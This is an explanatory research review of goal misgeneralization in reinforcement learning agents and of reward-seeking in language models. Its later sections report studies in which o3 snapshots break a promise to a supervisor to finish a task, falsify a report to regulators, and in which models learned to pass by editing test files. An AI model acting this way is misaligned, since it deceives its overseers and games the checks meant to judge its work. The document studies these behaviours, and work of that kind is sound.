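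The amount of reward lost by following the proxy may explain the difference. A mouse that heads for the corner and turns to the cheese only when it gets close takes a few extra steps when the cheese is nearby. At a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of eight steps reduces the reward by about 0.8%. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and stays at the wall gets no reward. How much a distinguishing level helps therefore depends on how much reward the proxy loses there and on how common such levels are.

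Training can vary in more than the coin's position. In Monster Gridworld, longer training episodes were enough to fix the problem. For the agent that followed a misleading bot from sphere to sphere, its developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn when to follow one.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove two theorems about how rare distinguishing levels can be. Returns run from 0 to 1. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal $R$ by a margin $C$, as does a larger share $\beta$ of the levels after training. The other levels don't distinguish them. Training finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

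The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal after training and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\text{train}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{train}) - \varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\text{later}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{later}) - \beta C$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than $C$. The policy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$ and training accepts it. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, a policy that loses at most 0.02 on average in training can lose more than 0.9 afterwards.

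The theorem shows only that training may return such a policy. It leaves out everything that makes a network more likely to learn one goal than another, so it is consistent with the success of the 2% runs.

The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. It measures a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, separately in each level $\theta$:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

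*Minimax expected regret* training imagines an adversary that looks at the policy and picks the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ on which its average regret is highest. The aim is to find the policy for which this highest regret is as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, then for any later mixture of the same levels,

$$V^R(\pi;\text{later}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{later}) - \varepsilon$$

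The share $\alpha$ no longer appears. When the agent can observe which level it is in, a single policy can play every level as well as possible, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mixture, and therefore on every mixture.

Two hypothetical CoinRun agents show the difference between average reward and worst-case regret. One ignores the coin and misses it in the 200 levels where it has moved. The other always goes for the coin but has a 2% chance of dying in any level. Without discounting, both earn 98% of the reward on average. But the first has a regret of 1 in those 200 levels, while the second has a regret of 0.02 in every level.

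The guarantee is close to circular, since a policy that does well in every possible level will do well in the ones that come up. Its practical use is to direct training toward levels where the agent has high regret. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret exactly where pursuing it fails to achieve the intended goal, so the designer doesn't need to know the proxy or make those levels common.

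Training on the levels with the lowest return would not work, because an adversary that minimizes return can choose mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and every policy earns zero there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in their maze game. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the adversary's levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the usual training levels, and the agents trained on the adversary's levels didn't learn to perform well in any kind of level. An unsolvable maze has a regret of zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret isn't rewarded for picking it.

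The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't observe everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and opening the wrong door ends the episode. No policy can achieve a regret below about 0.5 on an even mixture of these levels. A policy with a regret of 0.5 in every other level then counts as just as good as one that does well in them, because the rule compares only worst cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined version of the rule, which goes on to compare the remaining levels, could address this.

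### Searching for the levels that go wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games on a 13×13 grid, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels the agent needed in order to avoid the proxy when training drew levels at random.

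| Game | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents had still learned to act competently, since they did well in the usual levels and pursued the proxy skilfully in the others. The thresholds also depend on how easy the proxy is to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish more prominent by giving the agent six copies of its position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even random sampling did fairly well at small shares.

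No real training method has a perfect adversary, so the researchers tried two approximations. One stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret, trains the agent on them, and replaces them as it finds levels with higher estimated regret. The other also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level already in the store.

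Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. The researchers also ran versions that calculated the best return exactly by solving each maze, which would rarely be possible outside such simple games.

In Cheese in the Corner, every version avoided the proxy when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10%. The editing method with exact returns did best, avoiding the proxy in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. Training runs took nearly twice as long as with random sampling because the methods also try out levels that they don't train on.

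Training for longer was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, when one level in 1,000 distinguished the goal from the proxy, agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned to avoid the proxy if training continued past 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling didn't match what most of the regret-based versions achieved in 200 million.

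The regret-based methods also failed in several ways:

- When distinguishing levels were very rare, the simpler method found too few of them. Its settings imply that it draws roughly three million new levels in a run, which at one in 100,000 would include only about 30 distinguishing ones.
- In Keys and Chests, the editing method with the practical estimate did worse than random sampling. An agent rarely opens all the chests by chance when there are only three, so the highest return it had achieved was too low, and the levels that most needed attention appeared to have little regret.
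- Some agents that did well overall had blind spots. When the researchers kept the maze fixed and moved only the cheese, the agents went for it in most positions but ignored it in others.
- With no distinguishing levels at all, neither method could help in its main form. The editing method succeeded only when the researchers allowed it to move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests.

### Knowing what to vary

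That last result shows how much the approach depends on the tool that generates the levels. CoinRun's standard levels, for example, always put the coin at the end, so searching through them won't turn up a coin anywhere else. A designer has to make the coin's position adjustable, and one who thinks of doing so has nearly guessed the proxy already.

Shah and colleagues consider this a core difficulty, since designers often miss the relevant variation even in image classification. They cite a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that was more likely to report the disease in images from hospitals with sicker patients. Its developers could have added many more X-rays from the same hospitals without correcting this. Some conditions are even harder to think of varying because they never change during training. In their hypothetical example, an assistant trained before the Covid pandemic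 to arrange a user's meetings with friends keeps booking restaurants after the user starts to prefer video calls.

Two approaches may help a designer find situations missing from training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a language model assesses the agent's policies and suggests changes to the training, though the model could overlook the same feature as the designer. Brown and Young try to predict from an agent's training history how it will behave in new environments, and they tested each agent in more than 250. If such predictions were reliable, they could show a designer which situations to add.

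The reward also has to be correct in the situations that get added. This is easy in CoinRun, where touching the coin gives a reward of 10 wherever the coin is. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual situations, and searching for high regret could make this worse. Suppose a bug in one level out of 1,000 rewards the agent for reaching the end instead of the coin. With random sampling, an agent that always fetches the coin loses only 0.001 reward on average, so the bug hardly matters. A regret-based method could measure a regret of 1 in that level, put it at the top of the store and train on it repeatedly.

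Even correct rewards in every level can't exclude a goal that refers to the reward itself, such as doing whatever the grader approves of.

If a designer can't create any distinguishing situation, the goal stays undetermined. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers this case for highly capable agents. If the designer knows only that training produces a capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, that agent may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. To rule this out, the designer needs information from another source.

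### Keeping several candidate goals

One such source is new situations without any rewards. Armstrong and colleagues used these to train an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first learned from standard CoinRun levels which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It moved mostly to the right and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level.

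The algorithm compared these images with the ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training rewards. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin. The researchers then tried two kinds of agent. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidates. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical high-reward image for each candidate and chose the correct candidate. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

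| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% |

The person's choice between two images provided a single bit of information that the standard agent had not got from 200 million training steps. The researchers also found that ACE turned back and got the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, a difference in behaviour that the percentages don't show.

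ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and some of its advantage over the standard agent may come from its extra training on levels like those in the test. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE arrives at the two candidate goals, so it is hard to judge whether it would find the right ones in a task with dozens of possible proxies. ACE doesn't need correct rewards in situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, but it still needs examples of those situations, in this case images of levels with the coin moved.

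Shah and colleagues discuss a more general version, in which a system keeps all the functions that fit the training data and defers to people whenever those functions give different outputs. The system may defer too often, because some of the functions will give different outputs for almost any new input. Weighting the functions by plausibility avoids this, but the system's behavior then depends heavily on the weights.

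### Asking for help

An agent can also defer to an expert after training, when it first meets an unfamiliar situation. Trinh and colleagues compared several ways for a coin agent to decide when to ask an expert that had trained with the coin in random places. They ran the agent in 1,000 levels and measured how often it got the coin for a given share of steps handed over to the expert.

They began with five measures of how uncertain the agent was about its next action. For example, the agent might ask the expert for help whenever its most probable action was less probable than in 80% of its training steps. All five measures helped, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was clearly better than the others. But asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of them. An agent that asked when it was uncertain mostly did so too late, after passing the coin, while some random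 requests came early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

The researchers then tried a standard anomaly detector, which flags images unlike those in training. Applied to the raw images, it was barely better than the uncertainty measures, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. Applied to the agent's internal features, it did about as well as asking at random, but its requests were unrelated to the coin's position.

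Much better timing is possible, since the two controllers that had practised on the moved-coin levels far outperformed every other method and even the expert playing alone. But a designer with access to those levels could have trained the agent on them instead.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) have since built test environments for the more realistic case, in which the agent never interacts with an expert during training and must handle new conditions and expert help at the same time. Better timing of the expert's help would limit the damage from a proxy goal without changing that goal, because the agent would still head for the end of the level whenever it acted alone. An expert who knows the intended goal would also have to be available for as long as the agent is in use.

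### Stating the goal in words

Instead of adding situations, a designer can describe the task to the agent in natural language. Giulio Starace investigated this approach in a 2023 master's thesis, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it as an attempt to influence what the agent tends to learn. The approach is appealing because the words "get the coin" fit only one goal, at least for someone who already understands them, whereas a reward of 10 at the end of a CoinRun level fits several.

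An agent that starts with random weights doesn't understand instructions. If it gets the same instruction in every level and the coin is always at the end, it can ignore the instruction, or learn to treat "coin" as a name for the spot beside the wall. The words become useful if other training tasks give them separate meanings. An agent that has fetched gems, keys and coins from many places on request might take "get the coin" to mean the object, even if the coin never moves in one particular game, because the other tasks provided the variation.

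Examples can override a language model's written instructions, even though it has already learned what the words mean. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of simple sums such as $x + y - 3$, in which the model requested each unknown value from the user before answering. The instructions told it to give the answer once it had all the values. Every example had exactly two unknowns, so the examples fitted both a rule of requesting only the missing values and a rule of always asking a question first. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it responded, "What's 6?"

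## Pursuing the grader's approval as a goal that fits any reward

One worked example with no unknowns might have corrected Gopher, much as moved coins corrected the CoinRun agents. Both remedies depend on a designer being able to include in training a case where the proxy fails. But the goal of doing whatever the *grader* rewards need not fail in any training case. The grader is the program, model or person that scores the behaviour.

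*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may score the model in training, test it afterwards or monitor it in use. A model can be reward-seeking in some settings and not in others.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from exploiting a flawed reward. The boat that circled in a lagoon collected reward in an unintended way, but it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might decide not to hard-code the answers to a test because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward, although it behaves as intended.

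### Why no reward seems to exclude it

The argument that no reward can rule out this goal has three premises. First, the model can work out what its grader rewards. Second, a model that acts on this knowledge gets at least as much reward as one with the intended goal, under any reward function and in any training situation. Third, training changes the model only through the rewards it gets. If all three are true, neither more frequent rewards nor more varied situations can rule out reward-seeking.

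A hypothetical CoinRun player knows exactly what earns the reward. The table compares it with two other players in three levels. In the last level, a bug gives the reward for reaching the end instead of for reaching the coin.

| Training level | Goes for the coin | Runs to the end | Does what earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin on a ledge halfway | 10 | 0 | 10 |
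| Coin on a ledge, with the bug | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Moving the coin rules out the goal of running to the end, but not the goal of doing what earns reward. The level with the bug makes this problem worse, because the player with the intended goal earns less there. Step rewards wouldn't help either, since the third player would know about those too.

This follows from the earlier definition of when a goal fits training. Here the rival goal is the training reward itself, so the same policies are best for both. If the reward is correct in every level used for training, no training level is a distinguishing level, and a search for high-regret levels will find none.

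The premise about earning as much reward assumes that the model is right about its grader. The forum post *Physics of RL* claims that reward-seeking is always advantageous only if the model is capable enough, the reward can be inferred, and long reasoning is not penalized. Højmark and colleagues note that current models make mistakes about whether a grader is present and what it rewards.

A designer could try to use such mistakes. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 4. If training actually rewarded odd numbers, this would be a distinguishing situation, and the answer 4 would lose reward.

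The model could then improve in two ways, both of which earn full reward. It could start to prioritize the user's request, or it could learn that such descriptions of graders are unreliable and keep trying to please the real grader. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second, in which training corrects a model's beliefs about its grader but not its tendency to follow the grader.

The premise that training acts only through rewards is true of reinforcement learning, but other influences also shape a language model. Developers train models to imitate examples, and the wording of training prompts can change what a model learns, as in inoculation prompting. These influences could favour the intended goal even where the rewards don't.

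Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that reward-seeking fits the training rewards. The intended goal may fit them equally well, and so may a large collection of habits that earn high reward in each situation without the model thinking about a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training as well as possible, and says it is far from certain that models will acquire any of them. Which of these a model learns is an empirical question, because it depends on how training proceeds.

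### Whether models represent their graders

The original coin agent could not have been reward-seeking in this sense, because it received images of a game and nothing in its training required a concept of scoring. Language models, however, start reinforcement learning after training on large amounts of text, which can include descriptions of tests, graders and how language models are trained.

Some models write about graders without prompting. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 from different stages of training reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts and aimed their final actions at the grader in 39–42%. These tests often contained information about a grader, so these rates are not estimates of how often this happens in ordinary use.

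A model can also represent a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

A model can be aware of a grader without aiming to please it. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the forum version of Højmark and colleagues' paper, quotes Anthropic's system card for another model, Claude Fable 5. In some coding environments, that model was often aware of the grader without saying so, but most of the time this seemed to be a passive belief that someone or something would grade its work. In some cases, the evidence suggested that the model was acting to satisfy the grader.

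Anthropic's researchers then altered the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness. The model earned less reward, so the representation affected its behaviour. But most of the change was in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and the researchers saw no severe increase in misbehaviour. There is therefore good evidence that some recent language models can represent their graders, but a different kind of test is needed to measure how much of their behaviour depends on that representation.

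### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that pursues its grader's approval usually acts the same way as one that pursues the task itself. Højmark and colleagues separate the two goals by changing what a model believes about the grader. Simply stating a new belief in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may not accept it, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

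The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One set might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The documents described only what the grader prefers and never showed a model acting on that preference, because the trained models could then have imitated the behaviour.

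A single belief about the grader would still leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns the grader rewards comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must endorse the law.

The final method therefore sets the grader against another authority:

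1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two rates,

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy shows feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. In the first term the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers its opposite, and in the second term the preferences are swapped. A positive difference means that the grader has more influence, a negative one means that the other authority has more, and a model that ignores both scores zero.

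To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, it still did so for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its preference less firmly, and the original model already favoured the grader.

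### What happened during the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four snapshots of o3, saved between the early and late stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run focused on capabilities, and none of the snapshots had received safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The results therefore don't show how a model behaves after its developers have tried to correct it.

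For the main comparison, the researchers used three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set four authorities against each other in every possible pair: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This required 36 separately trained copies of each snapshot.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence rose during the run relative to each of the other three, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little. If later snapshots had only become better at absorbing documents, we would expect a similar rise in all the pairings. The researchers also examined other explanations, such as longer reasoning, and found none that adequately explained the rise. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

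A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to use a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor would grant the permissions it needed only if it promised not to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in order to complete the task.

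| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late snapshot's reasoning included the fact that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, followed by a discussion of how the snapshot would be graded. The snapshot then made the promise and broke it.

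The late snapshot had broken promises about as often before reading any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Both sets of documents lowered the early snapshot's rate well below where it had started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made promises more prominent in general. The comparison between the two copies is still informative because both had read about honesty.

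In a second test, where a model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators, the late snapshot's behaviour also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. Together, these results are strong evidence that, by the end of the run, this model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect, because they come from one run of one family of models.

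Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that outside researchers had trained on programming tasks with a flawed reward, and that had learned to pass by changing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned changing test files, so the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, at least, had learned something more general than how to change them.

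These experiments can't distinguish a model that follows its grader because it values approval as an end in itself from one that does so to avoid modification and pursue some other goal later. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common reaction to o3's reasoning was that the model only wanted reward in the current episode and was therefore less concerning. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an open question, and finds the case that they are harder strongest for models that please their overseers for the sake of a later goal.

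### A replication that found no effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Like the original experiment, it trained the model on documents about what its grader and other authorities like. It compared Olmo before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and did not find the effect.

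In one respect, this comparison should have made an effect easier to find, because the two Olmo versions come from before and after the whole reinforcement learning stage, whereas even the earliest o3 snapshot came from partway through its run. The replication is also much easier for others to check. vigji published the code, the documents and every test output, and Ai2 has released Olmo's training data and intermediate versions, while outside researchers can't retrain the o3 snapshots.

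The models differ in ways that could explain the result. Olmo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and before reinforcement learning it learns from examples and then from comparisons between better and worse responses. The amount of reinforcement learning may matter too, because an effect that grows with training might not yet be visible in a shorter run. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports that later extending the 32-billion-parameter model's run by 21 days on 224 processors brought substantial further gains in maths, reasoning and following instructions.

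Olmo does become more aware of being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the model's output mentions being under evaluation. The rate rose when the model was trained on examples, fell sharply when it was trained on comparisons, and rose again with reinforcement learning. The 21-day extension roughly doubled the rate. If both findings hold for the same versions of Olmo, a model can become more likely to recognize a test without becoming more inclined to follow its grader.

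The method can also produce false negatives. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings extensively before getting reliable results. They warn that finding no effect in a new model may mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up is poor. A version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader would help distinguish these explanations, because the method should detect reward-seeking in it.

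The most plausible reading of the two studies is that reinforcement learning can make a model reward-seeking but doesn't always do so. The studies differ in their models, the models' earlier training, and the length and content of the reinforcement learning, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

### Why more variety might favour reward-seeking

Theories of how traits spread in training suggest that the variety of tasks could be one of those differences. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its standard form, the change in the average level of a trait $z$ is

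$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

For a model in training, $z$ might be whether an attempt involves reasoning about the grader, and $w$ is how strongly training reinforces that attempt. The first term is selection, where a trait spreads if attempts with it are reinforced more. The second term covers changes in the trait within each kind of attempt.

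Suppose 10% of attempts involve reasoning about the grader and receive an average reward of 0.7, while the rest average 0.5. If reinforcement is proportional to reward, the share of attempts with this reasoning rises to $0.07/0.52$, or about 13.5%. If both kinds had the same average reward, the share would not change.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on features of a model's internal activity as the model trained on grade-school maths problems. The researchers fixed how they scored each feature, so that only selection could change its average. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature became stronger or weaker, though the size and course of the change varied between features.

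*Physics of RL* applies a similar idea to reward-seeking in a simplified mathematical model. In each environment, the expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward, $s$ is what it earns when it does, and $\ell$ is what it earns otherwise. The post calls $\ell$ the local skill, because it comes from habits that suit one environment. Training can raise $J$ by making reasoning about reward more common or by improving either skill.

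If probabilities and skills follow the usual S-shaped curves, the push toward reward-seeking is proportional to $p(1-p)(s-\ell)$, and the push toward better local skill is proportional to $(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$. With $p = 0.01$, $s = 0.7$ and $\ell = 0.3$, the first is about 0.004 and the second about 0.21. In a single environment, local skill would therefore improve about 50 times as fast as reward-seeking at first, and the advantage of reasoning about reward could disappear before the habit spread.

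Now suppose there are 100 such environments. If learning to reason about reward in one environment carries over fully to the others, the pushes add up to about 0.4. If local skills don't carry over at all, each still gets a push of only 0.21, so reward-seeking now starts faster. If $p$ began at 0.001 instead, the same initial push would take about ten times as many environments. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, it also takes more environments for reward-seeking to win when its starting probability is lower, and the relation is roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

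The result depends on the assumption in *Physics of RL* that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to other environments at least as well as local skills do. The paper also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that reward-seeking and local skills don't affect each other. The starting probability of reward-seeking matters too, because training reinforces a trait more strongly when it is already more common. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this pattern, which suggests that training before reinforcement learning could influence whether reward-seeking becomes common.

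In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, *trait selection decomposition*. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that the framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and that the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

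Because the amount of computation is fixed, adding environments reduces the practice that a habit useful in only one of them gets. If 100,000 episodes are spread evenly over 10 environments, such a habit gets 10,000 episodes of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 100. A strategy that helps everywhere gets 100,000 in both cases.

Adding more varied environments can remove a narrow proxy, such as running to the end of a level, but it may also help a model discover that pleasing the grader works everywhere. However, the same prediction applies to any general strategy, including working out what the user wants and doing it, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over that intended strategy.

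Mistakes in the rewards can give an advantage to a model that pursues the grader's approval. Suppose a model trains in 1,000 environments. In 50 of them, the grader gives a reward of 10 for cheating and nothing for honest work, and in the other 950 it gives 10 for doing the task. A model that always does the task averages 9.5, while one that correctly works out what each grader rewards and does it averages 10. Selection then favours the second model, even though the reward is correct in 95% of the environments. A designer who adds environments faster than anyone can check their graders could therefore remove narrow proxies while strengthening the pursuit of approval.

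The evidence for this concern is still indirect. The o3 and Olmo studies compared models after different amounts of training but didn't vary the number of environments separately. The models that learned to change test files became more sensitive to their graders, as expected if flawed rewards encourage reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues compared them with the same models before that training, not with models that had trained equally long on tests they couldn't change. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of more reinforcement learning.
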